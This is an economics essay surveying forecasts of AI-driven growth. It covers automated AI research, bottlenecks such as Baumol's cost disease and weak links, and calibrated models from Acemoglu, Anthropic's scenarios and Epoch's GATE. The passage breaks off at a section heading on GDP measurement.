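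Tadepalli's figure can be reconstructed from two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second.

He argues that a return above one isn't enough, because efficient AI is of little use for tasks it can't do. The share of research tasks that AI can do must also rise fast enough, or the remaining human tasks will slow research down. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones made the same point about essential tasks in the whole economy. Learning new tasks isn't enough by itself either, since the same computers would then have to do more work.

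Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is automating research tasks using data from METR, an evaluation organisation. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. This pace is more than three times as fast as his model requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

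Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published estimates. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement accelerate, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Companies could settle much of the question by publishing better data on their models.

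In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after full automation. A single leading company's current computers could then do the work of at least several million top researchers. If the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

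### Compute, data and experiments

Compute is one of several things that could limit growth from automated research. AI companies find out what works by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If a company added a million automated researchers but no more computers, the researchers would soon have to wait to run their experiments.

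How much this matters depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that acceleration through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, so his 49 percent is probably too high for an economy where the limit applies.

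A related problem is that many past improvements in algorithms saved much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that is typical, further discoveries would help little until someone built more computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because they knew larger runs were coming, and they might have found other improvements if hardware had been fixed.

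Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, since a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster. In biology, answers often have to come from laboratory experiments.

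Some work also has to happen in sequence. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and an experiment that builds on another has to wait for its result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this concern. The historical estimates are a poor guide here because they come from research teams that grew two- or threefold a year. Adding a million researchers at once might produce much more duplication, which means a lower *λ* in Jones's model.

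Finally, acceleration can start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. A burst of progress on parts that are easy to test, like this one, ends unless AI also improves the parts that are harder to test.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

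Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms that a company can check. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and assume that the return to research is about one. Under that assumption, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

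So far, the gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold increase would be a gain of only 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

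The trend behind this average is upward. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that measures research more directly: the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They believe newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

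Even at the last figure, 26 percent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. AI also helps with the rest, so the true effect is larger, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well. If the share kept rising at anything like this pace, the remaining human work would shrink quickly, and a calculation based on the average since early 2025 could be out of date within months.

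### From faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

AI progress could accelerate without a comparable change in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output across the economy, and the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. A single company's revenue or investors can fund more computers long before AI makes the whole country noticeably richer. Cunningham and colleagues expect the narrow acceleration to come first, in fields such as programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

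Automated researchers could in principle work on everything else too. Their number could easily grow faster than the 19 percent a year that 10 percent GDP growth would require. But in most fields, thinking is only one part of research. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, approve and bring to market. If AI designs it 100 times faster, patients get it after about eight years instead of ten. AI might also propose more drugs, and better ones that succeed more often, but testing more candidates would require more laboratories and trial volunteers.

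After a better power plant is invented, it still has to be built. If companies replace old equipment only as it wears out, at 5 percent a year, a new design makes up 40 percent of the equipment in use after ten years. They would replace it sooner if the new design were much cheaper to run, but faster replacement takes extra investment and construction workers. Chan and colleagues mention similar delays from experiments, specialised materials and regulation, and accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. Anthropic's economic model likewise includes only a small effect from faster research.

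Faster AI progress could affect GDP more directly, without a stream of new drugs or reactors, by enabling machines to do most existing jobs sooner. If a few years of automated research produced the software that robots now lack, growth from machines that build machines could begin earlier, though it could proceed only as fast as factories could make the robots.

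## What could hold growth down: slow tasks, scarce inputs and slow adoption

When an economy gets much better at some things, the things it can't improve come to matter more. The American economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s using the example of a string quartet. Musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's lifetime, while a factory worker produces many times as much as one did then. As factory wages rise, concert halls have to pay musicians more to keep them from leaving for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods, although the performance is the same. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, also applies to schools, hospitals and hairdressers. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* points out that rising incomes add to it because they tend to shift demand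 towards services.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to automation. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old, in which machines take over one task after another. If tasks are complements, each automated task becomes cheap and takes up a smaller share of the economy's spending, as spending shifts to tasks that still need people. Automation can then continue for a century without speeding up growth, roughly as it did in the twentieth century.

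Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, even an infinite amount of every task but one leaves total output no larger than the output of that last task. Computers provide some of their evidence. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on them. (The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss much of the boom in AI data centres.)

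### When machines take over part of the work

Suppose that tasks making up a fraction *f* of all costs become free, and that the people and equipment they used move to the remaining tasks. Output is then

(1 − *f*)^(−1 / (1 − *σ*))

times its old level, where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a third of the work becomes free and *σ* is 0.5, output rises for two reasons. The automated tasks no longer hold anything back, which multiplies output by 1.5. The remaining tasks also get 1.5 times as many workers, which multiplies it by 1.5 again, to 2.25 times the old level.

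| Share of work that becomes free | Output multiplies by | Yearly growth if this takes 15 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 2.25 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Half | 4 | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Nine tenths | 100 | 36% | 16.6% | 9.6% |

Automating half of all work within 15 years would raise growth to almost ten percent a year, even if technology did not otherwise improve. If it took 30 years, growth would stay below five percent. Either way, the surge ends once machines do every task they can. After that, growth depends on how fast people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is only 0.5 percent a year.

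The gains also come late. With the same elasticity, automating the first tenth of all work raises output by 23 percent, while going from eight tenths to nine tenths quadruples it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI's abilities are growing very fast and will continue to do so, but still expects modest effects on total growth for a decade or two.

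The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18 percent. They use an elasticity of 0.3 and leave the amount of other work unchanged, so the former office workers in effect produce nothing. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 78 percent. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, because an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

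For automation alone to raise output by 10 percent a year for 15 years, machines would have to take over 51 percent of all work if *σ* is 0.5 and every displaced worker finds new work. They would have to take over 96 percent if *σ* is 0.3 and no displaced worker does. Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks is lower than these estimates, because the estimates also reflect machines taking over new tasks.

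Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did. Automating half of the remaining human work in 15 years would require a rate of 4.5 percent a year. The economists got their historical estimates by asking ChatGPT to research each industry, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

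Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation may also fit AI badly. In their model, firms replace a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves nothing at first and the gain comes later, as the machine improves. But an AI system that learns to do a job may cost a small fraction of the worker's pay from the first day, and output would then jump at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more generally that AI may change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in Epoch AI's GATE model, Baumol effects slowed growth less than they had expected.

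### Which work growth depends on

Some tasks can stay human without limiting growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount or value of that work does too. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

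Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it gets enough computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. Under these assumptions, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If people kept one essential task, it would limit output as everything else grew, so it would become worthwhile to move computers to that task. Once all bottleneck work is automated, output grows as fast as computing capacity, even if people still do some of the supplementary work. By his figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, or about 29 percent a year.

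That rate is a poor guide to future GDP growth, though. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as well as computation, and energy supply has never grown that fast in a large economy. His result also describes where the economy ends up without giving a date, and a forecast for 2040 depends on how long it takes to remove the last few bottlenecks.

### The five assumptions of Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires all of the following:

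1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

History supports their doubts about fast adoption. In 1900, electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, because owners first had to rebuild factories designed around a central steam engine. The internet spread faster, but its effect on growth was small by comparison. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) estimates that broadband added about one percentage point a year to American growth in the late 1990s.

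AI is easier to introduce in offices, where the computers and networks already exist and AI can write much of the software that connects it to a firm's systems. But a firm that uses AI for single tasks still needs people to divide up the work, check it and fit it together. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that Imas and his co-authors think the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it masters coordination within firms as well as individual tasks. Once AI can coordinate work within firms, new firms could build themselves around it from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This competition would speed up adoption even if most existing firms changed little.

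Workers who lose their jobs also lose the wages they used to spend, so owners, governments or firms that are buying more machines would have to spend in their place. Such spending can keep an economy growing only if the money reaches productive investment. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which automation leads to growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds. A gap this wide makes sense if machines build machines, because the growth rate then depends directly on the share of output that people reinvest.

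Weak links make cyberattacks more dangerous, since damage to one essential system can stop many others. Jones gives the example of someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. But the damage would have to be enormous to slow long-run growth much. If an attack permanently destroyed a tenth of output, average growth over 15 years would fall from 10 to 9.2 percent. To lower it to 4.7 percent, an attack would have to permanently destroy more than half of output. Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the attacks themselves, because banks, hospitals and power companies might refuse to let AI run their systems.

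The assumption about research is stricter than growth theory requires. Under full automation, an economy with fixed technology can grow by 10 percent a year if it saves about 45 percent of its income. Automating half of all work in 15 years brings growth close to that rate without any automated research. So Moll and Imas go too far in requiring all five assumptions to hold. Fast growth for a decade or so doesn't depend on explosive technology growth, though that would make the other assumptions much easier to meet.

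A list of five requirements can also make the outcome look less likely than it is, because meeting some of them makes others more likely. An AI good enough to automate most research would probably also be good enough to run robots and coordinate firms, and high profits from automation would encourage investment. If each requirement had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold 17 percent of the time. The links between them make the chance higher than that, though it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely requirement.

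Spending on automated goods is perhaps the hardest of the five to secure. The Bennett School of Public Policy complains, rightly, that almost all economic research on AI is about how much it could raise productivity, and little is about what people would do with the extra output. As machine-made goods become cheap, they may take up less of people's spending and so count for less in real GDP, and growth would then depend increasingly on whatever stays scarce.

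### Physical work, energy and chips

Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are harder for machines than tasks people find hard, such as chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's economic model by assuming that physical work takes far more computation than cognitive work. In the paper's example, computing capacity grows by 22 percent a year, and computers can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years but all physical work only after 92 years.

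The 80-year gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of office work, which Bara calls a rough estimate. He also assumes that computing grows more slowly than the historical rate in Restrepo's figures. His example still allows fast growth in the meantime. Physical and cognitive work each have a weight of one half, and the elasticity between them is one, so by his growth formula output would rise by about 10 percent a year while people still did all the physical work. With an elasticity below one, this growth would fade as physical work became scarcer. The length of the boom therefore depends as much on the elasticity as on when robots can do physical work.

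Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes Jones and Tonetti's model, argues that fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems mainly hold robots back, and that better software is starting to make up for their clumsy hands. The author expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but mostly in the form of energy shortages rather than labour shortages. People may still care for dementia patients or play professional sport, but an industrial economy can expand without more of either.

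This reply works better for some of Jones and Tonetti's examples than for others. They mention sitting with a confused patient through the night and running a kindergarten, but also rewiring a renovated building. Robots can build a new factory in a layout that suits them, whereas every old house is different. Much of the economy consists of such places, and people would keep living and working in them during a boom.

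Investment can increase an economy's supply of energy, unlike its supply of human labour. Sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries several thousand times as much energy as people now use, so what matters for growth by 2040 is the speed of construction rather than physical limits. China raised its electricity generation more than fourfold between 2000 and 2015, about 10 percent a year, so a large country can build that fast. The United States barely increased its generation between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s. It would need many more turbines, transformers and power lines, and permits for them all, before a boom could reach full speed.

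Chip production is harder to expand quickly, partly because a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But people and robots can make more of these machines too, so a shortage delays growth rather than capping it. The one-year doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that most industrial shortages would ease within a few years once machines did the work. It doesn't show how long tasks that still need human workers would slow the supply chain before then.

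### Land and natural resources

The supply of land is fixed, and some minerals are limited too. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely work out how much growth such limits would still allow. The weak-link model allows a rough calculation. Suppose natural resources earn 5 percent of income, their supply never increases, and their elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5. Output could then never exceed 20 times today's level, however abundant everything else became.

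Fifteen years of 10 percent growth would multiply output by only 4.2. Resources would slow growth somewhat, since all other inputs together would have to grow by about 11 percent a year to raise output by 10 percent. But with an elasticity of 0.3, output could reach only 3.6 times today's level, so growth would have to slow before the 15 years were over. A completely fixed supply is a pessimistic assumption over such a period, because mining companies can open new deposits, manufacturers can use less of a scarce metal, and builders can build upwards.

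### Laws and licences

Governments can stop machines from doing work they could do. Many countries allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs, represent clients in court or certify a building as safe. Trammell thinks most of the limits on growth that economists propose, including this one, would not last long after full automation. He expects some jurisdiction to let robots work freely once they do every job better than people.

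A permissive country could grow rich by exporting machines, medicines and software, and others would feel pressure to follow. That pressure would be weaker for services that people use where they live, such as health care, which makes up about 18 percent of American GDP. Robot surgeons in another country would treat few American patients. Trammell himself considers it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back a lot for two or three decades. His argument against permanent caps could therefore hold even if Moll and Imas are right about the next 15 years.

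### Work that people want from people

People pay for some things partly because a human provides them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called this the relational sector and suggested it might stay scarce when machines can make almost everything else. Suppose people spend a third of their money on such services, and the supply can't grow. Everything else would have to grow by 15 percent a year for the total to grow by 10 percent. That share would probably rise over time as other goods became cheaper.

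Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better medical treatment because it lacked the human touch. Past experience is mixed. Few people paid to keep lift operators, typists or travel agents, but chess fans still watch human players, although computers have played better for decades. People seem more willing to do without a human when they want a result than when they want company or a contest.

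Trammell's list of things that might permanently limit GDP growth includes the human touch, natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, and some aspects of government. He notes that most of these would limit growth only because people chose to spend their money on scarce things. If a government banned paid human work and the renting of beaches, spending would move to goods that machines can multiply, and real GDP growth would rise sharply, though people would be worse off. The exceptions are natural resources used in production and some aspects of government, because production depends on them.

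Trammell gives permanent bottlenecks a one-in-three chance, but he counts any limit that takes hold before growth passes about 20 percent a year. Such bottlenecks might therefore not keep growth below ten percent.

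## What calibrated models predict

To make forecasts with a growth model, economists calibrate it by choosing numbers for its inputs. They take some from data, such as workers' share of income, and assume others, such as how much work AI will do by 2030. The resulting forecasts vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade.

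The two ends of that range measure different things. The bottom figure is an addition to TFP growth, while the top one is total growth in world output, so AI's own contribution would be about 27 points. The article also finds a 25-fold gap between estimates of 0.71 percent and 18 percent, but the first is a ten-year total and the second is an annual rate. Measured per year, the gap is more than 200-fold.

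Six inputs account for nearly all the differences between the models' predictions: the share of tasks that AI can do, how widely people use it for those tasks, the gain per task, how easily one task can replace another, how easily the economy can add capital, and how much AI speeds up research.

### How the low estimates arise

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Cunningham lists its parts. AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy. Using it would pay for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each of them, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little under 60 percent of all costs, so the total gain is

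0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. He lowers the total to less than 0.53 percent because the evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

This multiplication is sound for small changes. It relies on Hulten's theorem, the principle that a cost saving raises productivity in proportion to the share of spending it applies to. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on its inputs, and the 23 percent is probably the weakest. That figure comes from a 2024 study of when computer vision is cheap enough to replace workers, so it is a poor guide to AI that writes, programs and carries out tasks online.

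Other forecasters have reused Acemoglu's numbers. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe combines 19.9 percent exposure with his 23 and 27 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses the 23 percent, and the European Central Bank adapted his whole method. The Bank for International Settlements assumes that AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth and works out the consequences. The dozen low forecasts on Cunningham's list are therefore far from independent. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, which in 2023 thought AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, forecast a gain of about 1.5 points a year, roughly twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

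### The Anthropic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds the same multiplication into a model of the whole American economy up to 2030. Anthropic published the paper in September through its Anthropic Institute. The company has a commercial interest in the belief that AI will transform the economy, and the model's starting point comes partly from records of how people use its AI, Claude. But Charles Jones, a co-author, is cautious about fast growth because of his work on weak links, and the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

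Acemoglu and Moll were among the economists who commented on a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* It reports that some reviewers considered its most extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the mildest one understates what the data already show.

In the model, production consists of a huge number of separate tasks, such as reviewing one contract, each done by a worker or by capital, whichever is cheaper. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. AI affects only their tasks, either by helping the worker or by doing the task alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can.

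When AI takes over a task, firms need more capital and less labour. If the rent on capital rises by 1 percent, its owners supply 3 percent more. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
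| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In it, AI does 4 percent of human work at a saving of 26 percent, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent, but by 2030 rather than over ten years. Each input in the extreme scenario is at most three times as high as in the modest one, but the gain in GDP is 20 times as large because the inputs are multiplied together. Economists who disagree moderately about each input can therefore produce very different forecasts.

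### What 15 percent growth would take

By the paper's estimate, AI could help with 14 percent of human work in mid-2026, and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all human work. In the extreme scenario, this share rises 21-fold in three and a half years, until AI does about half of all cognitive work. The required increase may be smaller, because the starting figure relies on usage data from late 2025 and counts assistance to workers at half weight. Even so, firms would have to change how they work much faster than they did for computers or the internet. Anthropic thinks the scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

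The scenario also requires much more capital. TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year, which is less than half of total growth. Most of the rest has to come from capital, which must be growing by at least 15 percent a year. By January 2030, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. At the model's ratio of $3.50 of capital per dollar of yearly output, the difference is about $65 trillion of computers, buildings and machines. That is more than twice current American GDP and about half of everything the country would produce between mid-2026 and 2030.

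Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger supply of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this assumption by saying that the capital would mostly be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. But even with foreign money, companies can't buy chips and transformers that nobody has made yet. If capital responded only a third as strongly to its price, GDP would end up 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. If firms could get any amount of capital at today's price, GDP would end up 43 percent higher. Scarce capital would thus make the boom smaller but not prevent it, although even the 21 percent gain requires about $39 trillion of extra capital.

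The figure of 15.4 percent is a logarithmic growth rate, equal to almost 17 percent in ordinary terms, and it applies only to 2030, the last year of the simulation. If the paper's curves for AI's reach and use are extended beyond that year, AI on the extreme path would go from doing about half of cognitive work in 2030 to about 90 percent by 2033. Little cognitive work would then be left to take over, and growth would depend on machines doing physical work, on better technology, or on further reductions in the cost of work that had already become cheap. Unless robots or research extended it, the boom would last perhaps five years.

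### Why research adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is because, in Korinek and colleagues' model, AI increases research only by making the economy bigger. Research receives a share of GDP that AI doesn't change (3.5 percent in 2024, rising slowly), so when GDP is a third larger, the research budget is too. With the low returns to research found for the whole economy, a budget of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this takes decades.

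The paper leaves out the possibility that millions of automated researchers could make research effort grow far faster than GDP. In its model, new ideas also have no effect on how well AI works. If AI speeds up its own development, the user of the model has to include that in the assumed gain per task. The small research effect is therefore more an assumption than a finding. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer told them it was too low. Because testing and building take time, this may matter little by 2030 but a great deal over 15 years.

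The other omissions affect the results in different directions. Leaving out robots makes little difference in the first years but a large one afterwards, which is the main reason the paper stops at 2030. Leaving out consumer demand matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Workers as a group then earn about as much as they would have without AI, and practically all the additional income goes to owners of capital. In the model, these job losses don't reduce spending. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, as well as recessions and financial crises.

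### Models that reach full automation

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines what happens if machines eventually do everything. The paper ranks tasks by how much computation each one takes, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. In the "business as usual" scenario, some tasks always remain too hard, and the economy grows by about 2 percent a year. In two others, machines can do all tasks after 20 years or after five, and growth rises to 18 percent. In a fourth, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, so wages collapse and later recover.

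The dates of 20 and five years come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AI might match people at all tasks within that range. The 18 percent comes from a short formula:

growth = (output per unit of capital − wear − impatience) / 2

Output per unit of capital is 0.5 a year, 10 percent of capital wears out each year, and people discount the future by 4 percent a year. The formula gives growth of (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2, or 18 percent a year, where the 2 reflects how strongly people prefer steady consumption. This implies that people save 56 percent of their income, more than China does. If output per unit of capital were one third, as in the earlier example, growth would be just under 10 percent.

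The difference between 10 and 18 percent depends on how much a unit of capital can produce, not on AI's abilities. Nobody can yet measure that productivity for an economy run by machines.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), produces even higher growth. It simulates the world economy, starting from investment in chips and software. More computing power lets companies train AI to do more kinds of tasks and run more "digital workers" on each one. The extra output pays for more computing power. The elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, close to Korinek and Suh's 0.5, so the high growth doesn't come from ignoring bottlenecks.

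Potlogea and Ho report that, with its standard settings, GATE predicts growth above 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and above 30 percent once it can do 50 to 70 percent. It also predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

One reason for such speed is that an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions and knows exactly what AI will be able to do. In 2025 this planner invests $25 trillion in AI, almost a quarter of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion Stargate project, which OpenAI announced as a huge investment.

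The model has three optional assumptions that slow growth. The first is that the planner underestimates the benefits of research, as private firms do when rivals copy their discoveries. The second is that investors are unsure how far automation will go, with even odds that it stops at 30 percent of tasks. The third is that displaced workers can't move to other tasks, which makes the remaining human work a tighter bottleneck. With all three assumptions, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent around full automation.

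This test of whether fast growth is robust is less severe than it sounds, because only the investors are uncertain, and AI in the model can still eventually learn to do everything. Underestimated research and doubtful investors together lower AI investment in the first year only to about 15 percent of world output, or $16 trillion, which is over 30 times the size of Stargate. Overestimating investment also inflates the model's growth forecast, since growth depends on how fast people build computers and put them to work. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't fully explain the gap between modeled and actual investment. They take it partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors see obstacles missing from the model.

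GATE has no separate category for physical work and no limits from data or regulation, and including these would slow growth. It also leaves out any effect of AI on general technology, which would speed growth up.

### Which input matters most

| Model | Human work AI does | Gain per task | Elasticity between tasks | Supply of capital | Effect on research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% after ten years | 27% off labour costs | not needed | left out | none | 0.07 points a year more TFP growth |
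| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% by 2030 | 26% off costs | 0.5 | 3% more if its price rises 1% | ideas up 0.07% | 2.4% growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% by 2030 | 55% off costs | 0.5 | 3% more if its price rises 1% | ideas up 0.6% | 15.4% growth |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 100% after 5 or 20 years | machines match workers | 0.5 | people save 56% of income | none in main version | 18% growth |
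| GATE, standard settings | 50–70% | more digital workers per task | 0.6 | planner invests heavily | AI hardware and software only | over 30% growth |
| GATE, all three brakes | 40% | more digital workers per task | 0.6 | planner invests less | AI hardware and software only | 12% growth |

(The shares for GATE count work that AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it.)

The share of human work that AI does explains most of the disagreement between the models. The elasticity hardly differs between the models that use one, and none of them gets its high growth from AI speeding up research in general. At similar levels of automation, growth is fairly similar. It is 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI can do half of human work, and 12 percent in GATE with the factors that slow growth included, where AI can do 40 percent.

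Changing one input at a time in Korinek and colleagues' equations confirms this. With full employment and unlimited capital at today's price, the extreme scenario raises output per worker by 58 percent. Lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 alone reduces that gain to 50 percent, and using the modest scenario's saving per task alone reduces it to 46 percent. But if AI does only Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6 percent of human work, instead of 30 percent, the gain falls to 6 percent.

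This share depends on what AI can do and how much people let it do, and forecasters disagree about both. AI Frontiers suggests using wages and surveys of business use to find out who is right. How fast the share rises matters as much as its level. In the last year of the substantial scenario, AI takes over another 5 percent of human work, and the economy grows by 5.4 percent. In the last year of the extreme scenario, AI takes over another 13 percent. For the economy to grow by ten percent a year, AI would have to take over roughly 9 percent of all human work every year, more than six times its total share in mid-2026.

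## How real GDP behaves when goods become cheap or new

Most growth models describe an economy with a single final good, so doubling the quantity of that good doubles output. In a real economy, an AI boom would make some goods almost free, leave others as scarce as they are today, and introduce many new ones. Whether real GDP then grows by 3 percent or 30 percent depends partly on how statisticians combine these changes.

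If *s* is a good's current share of all spending and *g* is the growth rate of its quantity, their share-weighted average is

growth of real GDP = (*s*₁ × *g*₁) + (*s*₂ × *g*₂) + (*s*₃ × *g*₃) + …

with one term for every good. If a good's price falls faster than its quantity rises, people spend a smaller and smaller share of their money on it, and it adds less and less to growth.

### Why statisticians gave up fixed prices

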